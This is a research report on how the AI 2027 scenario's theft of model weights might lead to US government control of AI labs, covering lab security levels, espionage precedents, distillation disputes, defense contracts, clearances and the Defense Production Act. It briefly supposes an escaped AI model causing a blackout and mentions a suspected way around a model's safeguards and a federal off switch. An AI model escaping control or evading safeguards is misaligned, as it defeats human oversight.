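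A blackout might also lead the government to make a mistake, because officials could not tell from the blackout alone whether foreign hackers or an escaped American model caused it. Investigators would need information quickly from power companies and AI labs. On November 12, Trump's AI task force discussed how to encourage critical industries to report AI-powered attacks, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. The 2015 law that protects companies when they share such information was due to expire the following month.

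## Theft of model weights as a cause of escalation

The theft of a model gives a scenario writer a date, a foreign culprit and a measurable effect on the AI race. A country that is months behind can run the leader's model if it copies the weights and has enough chips.

Thefts of other secrets are harder to date than thefts of model weights, because an engineer can pass on a research method in a short conversation. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), such know-how exists in code, documents, experiments and people's heads, and generally not as a single file. In AI 2027, Chinese spies take such secrets from OpenBrain for years, but the United States retaliates only after they copy a model.

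### The theft of Agent-2

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, AI 2027, China is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026 and has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. Its cyber forces think they can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. Stealing Agent-1 now would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%. They decide to wait for a later model, which would be worth more, even though OpenBrain might be too well defended by then.

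At the February 2027 briefing, officials learn that Agent-2 is slightly worse at hacking than the best humans, but thousands of copies can search for weaknesses at once. Chinese leaders also recognize the model's importance and order its theft, and the new security terms in OpenBrain's contract come too late to prevent it. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects an unusual transfer, and OpenBrain tells the White House. The theft shows unmistakable signs of a state operation. Russia also tries to steal the model but starts late and fails.

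The White House adds military and intelligence personnel to OpenBrain's security team, primarily to prevent another theft. Compulsory security clearances follow in May. The President also authorizes cyberattacks to sabotage DeepCent, the fictional Chinese lab that now has the weights. The attacks do no serious immediate damage because China has put 40% of its AI computing power in a protected zone with no outside connections. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 80% of America's AI chips.

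By August 2027, DeepCent is using the stolen model and has trained it further. It is two months behind OpenBrain, compared with six a year earlier, but the gap has grown when measured in research progress. Six months at the early 2026 progress multiplier of 1.5x equals nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while two months at June 2027's 10x equals 20. DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's computing power, and its own multiplier in August is 10x against OpenBrain's 25x. The theft keeps China close enough that Washington fears losing, but China is still too far behind for Beijing to feel safe. Hawks in Beijing urge action against Taiwan, and the White House asks the Pentagon to plan physical attacks on Chinese datacenters.

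In Situational Awareness (2024), Aschenbrenner expected weak security at the leading labs, rather than a single theft, to force the US government to step in. He wrote that the labs protected their secrets about as well as ordinary startups did. He considered algorithmic secrets the more urgent problem at the time, but expected weights to become decisive once a model could automate AI research, because a thief could then start its own intelligence explosion. He thought companies couldn't stop a determined state without help from the government, which can vet staff, run isolated facilities and prosecute leakers.

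On that reasoning, officials could intervene before any weights are stolen, but they would have to act on the risk alone. In AI 2027, the government responds to an actual theft, but it only adds security staff and stricter terms and gains no say in OpenBrain's research.

### How secure the labs are

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels according to which attackers a lab could probably stop. Each level includes the ones below it.

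| Level | Attackers the lab can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| SL4 | Most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
| SL5 | Most of those agencies' top-priority operations |

The levels are based on 38 distinct kinds of attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The researchers estimated which attackers could carry out each kind of attack.

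China would presumably make stealing a model like Agent-2 a top priority, so whether the model is protected at SL4 or SL5 could decide whether the theft succeeds. Even SL5 doesn't guarantee protection. A 2026 draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, defines it as security that "could plausibly thwart" top-priority operations by attackers whose expertise is years ahead of what is publicly known.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is at security level 2 (SL2) in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. There is little public evidence about real labs. In *Security*, an undated talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker noted that labs don't disclose their levels, but estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some might have begun on SL4. If the estimate is right, AI 2027 is realistic about security, and a state that made stealing the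 weights a priority would have a good chance of succeeding.

Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a national effort to reach the top security level. Nevo agrees with Aschenbrenner that protecting model weights is too big a problem for companies alone, but the government could help them without taking over a lab.

### From a theft to control of the lab

A theft of model weights can put a lab under government control only if someone detects it and officials attribute it to a state. The President must then consider it grave and respond by taking charge of the lab as well as punishing the thief. Three large espionage cases in the United States can be used to check this sequence. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) found that hackers had copied its files on federal employees. In the SolarWinds case, hackers hid malicious code in updates to a widely used network program.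 In the third case, a Chinese group known as Salt Typhoon broke into American phone companies.

| Case | Time before discovery | Attribution | Main public response |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM, 2015 | Many months | Officials pointed to China but made no formal accusation | The agency's director resigned, and background checks later moved to the Defense Department |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | About nine months after the first malicious updates | Russia's foreign intelligence service, formally, four months after discovery | Sanctions, expulsion of ten Russian officials, security rules for federal software suppliers |
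| Salt Typhoon, 2024 | Probably more than a year | China, within weeks of the first press reports | Sanctions, a reward for information and security guidance |

Detection took far longer in these cases than in AI 2027, where OpenBrain notices the theft the same morning. A private security firm, FireEye, uncovered the SolarWinds operation while investigating a theft of its own tools. The theft of weights could be even harder to detect, because a skilled intruder can copy them without altering the original file, as SecurityWeek pointed out. An undetected theft would look to Washington like a sudden improvement in Chinese AI. AI 2027 avoids this problem by having the thieves go ahead even though they know OpenBrain will notice.

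The second premise fits past cases better. Officials identified a likely state in all three, but a formal accusation took time and was partly a political choice. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence called China the leading suspect in the OPM breach, but the Obama administration never formally blamed it. In AI 2027, a four-month wait like the one after SolarWinds would run from February to June 2027. OpenBrain would make 15 months of ordinary algorithmic progress in that time, with three months' worth in the first month and four in each of the next three.

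It is harder to infer from these cases how seriously a President would take the theft. The OPM hackers took background records on 21.5 million people, including details that could help a foreign service recruit spies. American officials were alarmed, but many also regarded the hack as the kind of espionage that their own agencies carry out. They objected more strongly to theft for commercial gain. In September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that their governments would not conduct or support it. Stealing model weights would be both espionage and commercial theft, since a lab's most valuable product would also be a military asset. A President who believed that the model could decide a contest with China would probably react much more strongly than Obama did.

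These breaches are stronger evidence against the last premise, that a theft would lead the government to take control. The government left SolarWinds and the phone companies under private management. After the SolarWinds breach, President Biden ordered new security standards for software that federal agencies buy. After Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that phone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks, but it withdrew the ruling that November. The OPM breach comes closest to a transfer of control because the Defense Department eventually took over background investigations, but those were already a government function.

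Washington mostly penalized foreigners. In January 2025 it sanctioned Sichuan Juxinhe, a Chinese company it said was directly involved in Salt Typhoon, and offered up to $10 million for information on state-directed hackers, as Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China* reported. This record fits the extra security at OpenBrain quite well but gives little support to the idea that a theft by itself would bring a lab under government control. The cyberattacks on DeepCent go beyond any publicly known American response to the three cases, though some retaliation may have stayed secret.

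### The nearest real cases

By early December 2026, no government or frontier lab had publicly confirmed that a state had stolen a frontier model's weights. *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must*, the House Select Committee on China's April 2026 report on how China acquires American AI, describes chip smuggling, stolen trade secrets and models copied through their outputs. It does not mention stolen weights, though the committee had strong reason to include such a theft. An undetected or classified theft remains possible.

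The best-documented theft from a leading AI company involved Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. Starting in May 2022, he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. A rival could use such files to build better machines for training but would still have to train its own model. Ding meanwhile founded a company in China and had an intern use his badge so that he appeared to be at the office.

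In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he found too little evidence that Ding, when he took the files, knew or intended that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year.

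The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to AP's *China opposes US sanctions on five firms linked to ex-Google engineer* (2026). On October 19 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company and four others, more than three years after his last upload. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* reported that one of them, the startup investor MiraclePlus, denied investing in Ding's company. Prosecutors had Ding, his files and his business plans, but could not establish the link to Beijing to the judge's satisfaction. Officials in AI 2027 establish such a link without difficulty, though a President can act on much less proof than a criminal court needs.

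The other cases involve distillation, training one model on the outputs of a more capable one. Developers often do this legitimately with their own models. A rival that does it without permission can reproduce some of a model's abilities but does not get the weights. In April 2025, the House Select Committee concluded that DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, had very likely copied American models this way. Its 2026 report cited Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with the company's models. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. The committee wanted the government to treat such copying as industrial espionage, though it acknowledged that existing law did not clearly cover everything it called stealing.

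A week later, on April 23, the White House science office promised in a memo to share intelligence with American developers and help them detect copying. Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the memo the first major American response to the companies' complaints. It was a policy statement, however, and The Next Web noted that it came with no sanctions. On April 22, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had already unanimously approved a bill to identify and punish the copiers, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

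An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist, but by June the administration was holding off to avoid friction with China, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In July, officials accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and the Treasury Secretary said that sanctions and blacklisting were "on the table", according to *White House draws new AI line on China* (Axios, 2026). Moonshot has denied that its model's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in architecture.

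The accusations grew through the autumn. In September Anthropic reported nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected copying and attributed them to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Chinese companies have also made progress by renting computing power from advanced American chips in overseas datacenters. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for some datacenters that rent them large amounts of it.

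In AI 2027, the White House also tightens chip restrictions six months after the theft, alongside stricter security at OpenBrain. The real government has so far restricted China's access to computing power and offered American labs help against copying, but it has not used the copying as a reason to take control of the labs. The chip rule may matter more to the race than any sanctions would. People familiar with Moonshot's plans told Reuters that losing all overseas computing power could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to a year or more. Some datacenter operators that already serve Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get permission to continue, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

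## Control through contracts, clearances and soft nationalization

In AI 2027, the President does not seize OpenBrain in response to the theft, but by May 2027 a Defense Department contract determines who may work on its models. A government can gain a good deal of control over a lab through such a contract without passing a law or changing the lab's owner.

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, named this process in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They expect the government to gain control step by step and to take ownership only as a last resort. They offer this as a forecast and do not recommend any of the policy levers involved.

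### The soft nationalization thesis

Cheng and Katzke expect Washington to seek more control over the private American labs that lead the field, because advanced AI will affect the military balance and Washington wants to stay ahead of its rivals.

Forecasters doubt that the US government will want to own AI labs. Officials tend to credit private competition for the American lead in AI and would worry about losing that lead. A takeover would also be very hard, because labs such as Google's are tightly integrated with parent companies worth more than $1 trillion. And the government could probably meet its security needs more easily in other ways.

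The government could also control certain uses of a lab's models without owning the lab. In a discussion of their essay, Cheng and Katzke suggested that the government mainly cares about cyberattacks, weapons and keeping the technology from China. It is hard to see what ownership would add if the government had a decisive say over those and left the lab's commercial products mostly alone.

They list thirteen groups of levers, each running from mild to severe.

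| Area | A mild form | A severe form |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Regular reports | Permanent officials inside the lab |
| Management | Government advisers | Government choice of executives |
| Joint work | One-off contracts | Merger of labs into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban above some threshold |
| Customers | Disclosure of major customers | A federal agency as sole distributor |
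| Uses | Reports of misuse | Bans on particular applications |
| Computing power | Reports on chips | State ownership of datacenters |
| Personnel | Security clearances | Government assignment of key staff |
| Research | Classification of some results | Government ownership of inventions |
| Cybersecurity | Incident reports | Compulsory practices and audits |
| Containment | Isolated test environments | A federal off switch |
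| Shares | A minority stake | Full acquisition |
| Profits | Special taxes | Capped returns for investors |

Three hypothetical crises show how the U.S. government might combine these levers. In the mildest, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of American AI researchers, and the government restricts where key researchers can work and travel. In the second, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in drone swarms, and the government requires security clearances and puts its own people on company boards. The government buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, after a biotech startup's AI makes bioweapons easy to design. Even then, it leaves the rest of the AI industry in private hands.

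### Defense contracts

An ordinary procurement contract is one of the least intrusive ways for the government to control an AI company. The government gets a product and some influence over its design, and it can switch to another supplier. The company can refuse the work or any term it dislikes, though it may lose the government as a customer.

Contract terms can also cover a model's answers. In a memo, the White House budget office told agencies that new contracts for language models must require truthful and politically neutral answers and let the agency cancel if the vendor won't fix a violation. In October 2026 the Pentagon gave its buyers templates for these terms, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*. The memo does not apply to national security systems, though the budget office encourages agencies to follow it there.

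The Pentagon often uses other transaction agreements for AI. These are flexible contracts outside the normal procurement rules that let it work with companies that would not accept the usual accounting requirements, and negotiate terms such as who owns the results. The agreements are less visible to the public because they don't have to appear on the government's spending website, as the journalist Jack Poulson noted in an article on OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command.

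In AI 2027, OpenBrain signs an agreement of this type in late 2026, though according to a footnote, the writers chose this type only to be specific. In reality, the Pentagon signed similar agreements with four labs more than a year earlier. Each award has a ceiling of $200 million, according to an announcement by the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025). Lawfare, a legal publication, describes Anthropic's as a two-year agreement to build prototypes.

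| Date | Companies | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI | AI prototypes, up to $200 million per company |
| February–March 2026 | OpenAI | Use of its models by the Pentagon, with added limits on domestic surveillance |
| May 2026 | SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle | AI on classified networks "for lawful operational use" |
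| August 2026 | OpenAI, xAI | ChatGPT and Grok join Google's Gemini on the Pentagon's internal AI portal |

DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026) reported the May agreements, though Martin (2026) counted seven companies that day in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. Vincent (2026) reported the August additions in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

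The four 2025 awards total at most $800 million, less than a tenth of 1% of the $1 trillion in private funding that Cheng and Katzke attribute to the industry. A lab could survive without that money, so the Pentagon's influence must come mostly from other sources, such as prestige, access to classified work or fear of what the government might do next.

The agreements give the government information as well as software. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of contract papers that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. All four 2025 agreements provide for a two-way exchange of information. The labs also agreed to forecast the risks of coming models so that the Pentagon could "avoid strategic surprise", The Intercept reported. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, doubted that labs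 are good at such forecasts. The arrangement gives officials an early warning that most of the government in AI 2027 lacks, but they get it from the companies they would need to check.

### What a lab can refuse

OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon shows how much a company can negotiate. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that after a public backlash in early March 2026, the two agreed to add protections against domestic surveillance but had not yet formally signed the new wording. The clause that SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted bars "deliberate" tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from brokers, but does not clearly cover information that the system picks up about them by accident.

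By July OpenAI was also saying that its defense contracts ruled out directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Enforcing these limits requires someone to notice violations, which is harder for a company when the work is on a classified network.

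The Pentagon has been pushing for AI systems that refuse fewer requests. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reported that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI, though whether the signed contract contained that phrase is disputed. Lawfare quoted terms that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a contractor's "discretionary policies".

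After Anthropic refused to drop its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk, but the company can still sell to other agencies. In October 2026 it signed an agreement that offers public agencies a 40% discount with no minimum purchase, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*. Anthropic estimates that the discount could save the government $1 billion. That would imply $2.5 billion of use at full price, for which agencies would pay $1.5 billion, several times the ceiling of Anthropic's Pentagon award. Nobody has independently verified the estimate, but it suggests that one department's refusal to buy need not seriously harm a lab.

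The Pentagon has eight companies on its classified networks, so it can do without any one of them. It would have much less choice in AI 2027, where OpenBrain is far ahead of its competitors. If officials canceled OpenBrain's contract, they would lose the hacking ability that first interested them. The President can still impose new terms because the company knows he could take harsher measures, so the contract's force depends partly on government powers that the contract doesn't grant.

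### Security conditions

Security terms affect more of a company's operations than a purchase does. A standard clause in defense contracts requires contractors to protect certain defense information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours, so the government learns of intrusions that a company might prefer to keep quiet. A lab can limit the burden by doing its defense work on separate systems, and it can refuse to extend the terms to the rest of its business.

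The rules in OpenBrain's contract apply to the leading models themselves, including those the company uses only for its own research. Under these rules, OpenBrain closes high-bandwidth connections out of its datacenters, so repeating the theft would take more than three months, with fairly little disruption to its research. For a real lab, the important point in negotiations would be whether the terms covered only a separate government version or every copy of the model.

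### Security clearances

A security clearance is a formal decision that someone may see classified information. People can't apply for one on their own, so a federal agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor them for a job that requires it. A contractor first needs a facility clearance, which includes a review of foreign ownership and influence.

The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency investigates most applicants for security clearances and decides most contractors' cases. Intelligence agencies decide who gets access to their most sensitive programs, and the Energy Department grants its own clearances for nuclear secrets. The Director of National Intelligence sets common rules for all of them.

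Applicants for a security clearance fill in a long questionnaire about their homes, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the records, and for a top-secret clearance they also interview the applicant and people who know them. Officials then weigh the results under thirteen guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, money problems and past mishandling of secrets. A foreign relative or an old debt does not automatically disqualify an applicant.

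In late 2024, the fastest 90% of top-secret clearance cases took about 250 days on average, and the fastest 90% of secret cases took about 140. The backlog has shrunk since then, so waits in late 2026 were probably shorter, though a typical top-secret case most likely still took longer than two months. An interim clearance, which allows access while the investigation continues, can arrive within weeks.

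The two-month deadline in AI 2027 is therefore very tight but possible for a few hundred people if the President makes them a priority and accepts interim clearances, though it would be much harder for several thousand. Research staff move often and have friends and relatives abroad, which gives investigators more to check.

The scenario is also right that non-Americans would have trouble. Only citizens, including naturalized ones, can get a clearance. The government can give a foreigner with rare expertise limited access to some classified information, but not to top-secret material. A hypothetical lab with 1,000 researchers, 300 of them foreign citizens, would immediately lose those 300 under a strict clearance rule. If a tenth of the other 700 failed to get clearance or missed the deadline, 630 would be left.

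AI 2027 treats losing staff to a clearance requirement as only somewhat harmful to OpenBrain because AI systems already do much of the company's work. A lab that imposed the same requirement in 2026 would lose people it still needed, and some of them might take their knowledge to a foreign competitor. To avoid this, a government could require clearances only for staff who can copy the weights, but uncleared staff would still know research secrets.

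OpenBrain also sidelines or fires people with suspect political views and those who sympathize with AI safety, whom officials fear might become whistleblowers. The guidelines for security clearances cover disloyalty and support for political violence, but don't list worry about AI as a reason for denial. However, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left the judgment largely to the executive branch. A worker who lost a clearance for a bad reason might therefore struggle to get a court to review it.

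A President can use clearances against a company too. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency, and ordered the suspension of clearances at Krebs's employer, SentinelOne. The company said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances, so it could carry on as usual. At a lab where every researcher needed a clearance, the same order would halt the research. A clearance rule therefore gives the government much more power over a company than it appears to when the company accepts it. The company can refuse the rule only by giving up the contract, which becomes expensive once it has reorganized around cleared staff.

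Clearances do not stop all spying. Aldrich Ames of the CIA and Robert Hanssen of the FBI both held top-secret clearances while they spied for Moscow. In AI 2027, one spy passes the new checks and keeps sending research secrets to Beijing. The spy is not a Chinese national, so a rule aimed at Chinese citizens would also have missed them.

### Officials inside the lab

A resident official can see problems that a company would not report, or would report late. The closest precedent that Cheng and Katzke cite is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors at power plants. A lab with no legal duty to admit officials can refuse them or limit them to certain projects. AI 2027 avoids this problem by bringing in military and intelligence staff to protect OpenBrain after the theft, when the company has good reason to want help. Their job is only to stop thieves, but they would probably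 learn much about the company's research.

The 2025 contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, mostly show movement in the other direction, with the labs' engineers working closely with the military. Some people have moved permanently. Broadband Breakfast reports that Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the Secretary of Defense, now leads OpenAI's national security initiatives. She works for the company, so her role gives the government no formal control over it.

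### Testing before release

Officials who test a model before its release can learn what it can do while there is still time to fix it. Under the June 2026 executive order, labs can volunteer a new model for 30 days of government tests with confidentiality protections. The order rejected a licensing system, as The Cairo Review notes, so on paper a lab can decline the tests or release a model that did badly in them.

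In practice the choice may be less free. According to The Cairo Review, several AI executives reportedly believe the government expects early access and continuous consultation. The government also ordered temporary limits on access to Anthropic's Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, because it suspected there was a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic considered the problem too limited to justify the restriction, and the government did not publish its evidence. It is still unclear which body had the authority to decide.

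In AI 2027, OpenBrain keeps some models for its own research. Testing models only at release would miss these, so officials would need access when a lab starts using a model internally.

### Equity stakes

Shares give the government a claim on profits and, depending on their terms, votes or a veto. A company can refuse to issue them unless some other pressure makes refusing hard. By late October 2026, the Trump administration had announced 43 deals, worth about $30 billion, for shares or rights to buy them, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. The best known is a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. Analysts told Mint that many deals rest on untested legal authority.

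In June Trump said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described a proposed fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, with Anthropic staying out. In July, Deutscher's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026) covered a report that OpenAI's contribution could be 5%. By early December the government had apparently still not completed a deal with any of the three labs, and Trump was reportedly considering a stake in Nvidia, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

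The size of the government's stake in a company is a poor measure of its control. A single "golden share" with a veto can block a decision that every other owner supports, which an ordinary 5% holding can't do. The government used its golden share in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, according to the free-market R Street Institute.

A stake could even make the government less willing to restrain a lab, since it would lose money if the lab slowed down. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, another free-market think tank, made a related point to CBS News, comparing the government to a referee with a stake in the teams.

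### Disputes over the thesis

Some of the levers are so mild that "nationalization" seems the wrong word. One reader of the essay pointed out that most American industries face plenty of regulation and sell to the government, yet nobody calls them soft-nationalized. He also worried that the name might lead people to oppose some monitoring of labs that they would otherwise accept. Cheng and Katzke conceded that the term fits many individual levers badly, but they wanted one label for the whole range.

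The forecast is hard to test if every new contract counts as soft nationalization, because almost any future will then confirm it. A stricter test is whether the government can stop a lab from training or releasing a model. The 2025 contracts do not give it that power, and the June order avoids granting it. The Fable 5 restriction comes closest, though it was temporary.

The Cairo Review concludes that soft nationalization is "already underway". It expects the government to gain information first and then a say over certain releases, with classified work and military dependence on the labs coming last. But classified work was well advanced by May 2026, before the government had any settled way to review releases.

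The R Street Institute rejects government ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing "partnerships". It argues that officials would choose winners and companies would compete for political favor. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who warned that regulators come to equate the public interest with that of the companies they depend on, and later helped abolish the board that regulated airline routes and prices. R Street also fears that officials with a stake in a lab would influence what its models tell people. It prefers broad taxes and generally applicable regulation.

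R Street's argument only partly answers Cheng and Katzke, who predict that the government will use these levers but don't endorse them. Governments can adopt unwise policies, as the stakes in more than 40 companies suggest. The argument is also stronger against taking a share of one company's profits than against requiring every lab to protect its model weights. But the political pressure R Street describes could also affect contracts and clearances, since officials can withhold both from a company that displeases them.

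Another reader thought Cheng and Katzke had underestimated the likelihood of full nationalization. If the government became truly afraid of superintelligence, he argued, it would find ways around the legal and economic obstacles. They replied that officials might take three to five years to become that worried and would try many of the milder levers in the meantime. Whether officials would have that much time depends heavily on how fast AI progresses. The Pentagon took ten months to get from its four prototype agreements to the classified-network deals of May 2026. In AI 2027, about ten months after its first direct contract with the Pentagon, OpenBrain has an AI that is better at AI research than any human.

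## Compulsion and nationalization under US law

A lab can refuse a contract, so a President who wants to act quickly may want a power that doesn't require the lab's consent. In AI 2027, the President uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. In November 2027 of the slowdown ending, he shuts down the AGI projects of the five labs trailing OpenBrain and sells most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The AI Futures Project concedes in its notes that this works only because the leaders of those labs cooperate and don't sue.

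### What the DPA allows

The DPA's powers of compulsion are in Title I, which lets the President require companies to put contracts he considers necessary for national defense ahead of their other work. He may make any capable company accept such contracts, and he may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he thinks necessary. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

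Federal agencies routinely use priority orders, including for software. With such an order, the Pentagon could get access to a lab's model before commercial customers do. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers this power well established. The power to allocate is much less tested. The government has rarely used it except to ration metals during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the Covid pandemic.

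Lawyers disagree about whether the government can demand something a company does not already sell. Some agencies think it can, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, thinks Congress would have had to grant that power clearly. The regulations also let a company reject a priority order for an item it doesn't supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. And under the major questions doctrine, courts are skeptical when the executive branch claims vast powers under ambiguous laws.

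| Order to a lab | Legal basis under the DPA |
|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Well established |
| Supply an existing model without the lab's usage limits | Disputed, with good arguments on both sides |
| Retrain a model to remove its safeguards | Weaker, because the result looks like a new product, and possibly a free-speech violation |
| Let another company use its datacenters | Arguable but untested |
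| Hand over ownership of its datacenters or of the company | None |

Cloud companies already sell computing power, so an order for one to serve OpenBrain first would resemble an ordinary priority order. But a lab that uses all its chips for its own research could answer that it does not sell computing power. The government would then have to argue that a datacenter is a "facility" it can allocate. That is a natural reading of the word, but it would give the President enormous power over the industry.

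The DPA also limits what the President can do with such a power. To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that he can't otherwise meet defense needs without seriously disrupting that market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). AI chips could plausibly pass that test in 2027. But the priority power excludes employment contracts, so the President can't use it to make a rival's researchers work for OpenBrain.

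The original 1950 law let the President requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Nationalization in the strict sense, a transfer of ownership to the government, would now require a willing seller or another law. One possibility is the Selective Service Act of 1948, which still lets the President take over a company's plant if the company refuses certain military orders. But the Act covers only goods that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program, so it would be a poor fit for commercial AI models.

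### Whether the law is still in force

As of early December 2026, the DPA is in force, but most of its powers will apparently expire on December 11 unless Congress renews them. Those powers lapsed in October and November 2025. Congress then extended them to January 30, 2026, and again to September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending law that the President signed in early September extended them again, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). That law's funding also runs out on December 11. The White House has asked Congress to prepare for another stopgap through March 31, 2027, according to Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026).

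When the Defense Production Act lapses, agencies can't issue new priority-rated contracts, but work under existing ones continues, according to the law firm Haynes Boone in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. An extension to March would expire before November 2027, so the President in AI 2027 could rely on the Act then only if Congress had renewed it at least once more.

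Congress might also narrow the DPA's Title I priority power. A House bill would renew the DPA until 2031 but allow use of this power only during a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but nobody had introduced a Senate version by mid-August. Even if the bill passed, a determined President could probably still use the power by declaring a national emergency over AI, but he would have to do so publicly.

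### Compensation and the Steel Seizure case

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Chips and buildings are property, and model weights probably are too, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be. The Court also held that an owner who can sue for payment afterward generally can't get an injunction to stop a taking that the law authorizes, so the clause makes a seizure expensive but often doesn't prevent it.

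AI 2027 gives a rough idea of the expense. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on its datacenters. Two years later it holds 20% of the world's AI computing power and acquires another 30%, one and a half times what it had. At the 2025 cost of OpenBrain's datacenters, the additional 30% would cost at least $150 billion, though chips lose value quickly and a shortage could raise their price. If the President only ordered the labs to stop their AGI research and let them keep their chips, they might get no compensation, because courts often find that a restriction on the use of property is not a taking, even when the owner loses a lot of money.

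In the Steel Seizure case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the President had no power to seize the country's steel mills on his own. On April 8, 1952, President Truman had ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the mills because he feared that an imminent strike would cut off supplies to the troops in Korea. No law authorized the seizure. The DPA's requisition power still existed, but the government considered its procedures too slow for the crisis.

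The standard test comes from Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. A President's power is greatest when he acts with Congress's authorization, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against its will. Under that test, an order to put Pentagon work first has strong legal support. If the President took ownership of a datacenter, his opponents would point out that Congress once gave Presidents a requisition power in the DPA and then let it expire. He could reply that the allocation power is broad enough to cover the takeover, and nobody can be sure how a court would rule in an emergency.

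### If one lab refuses

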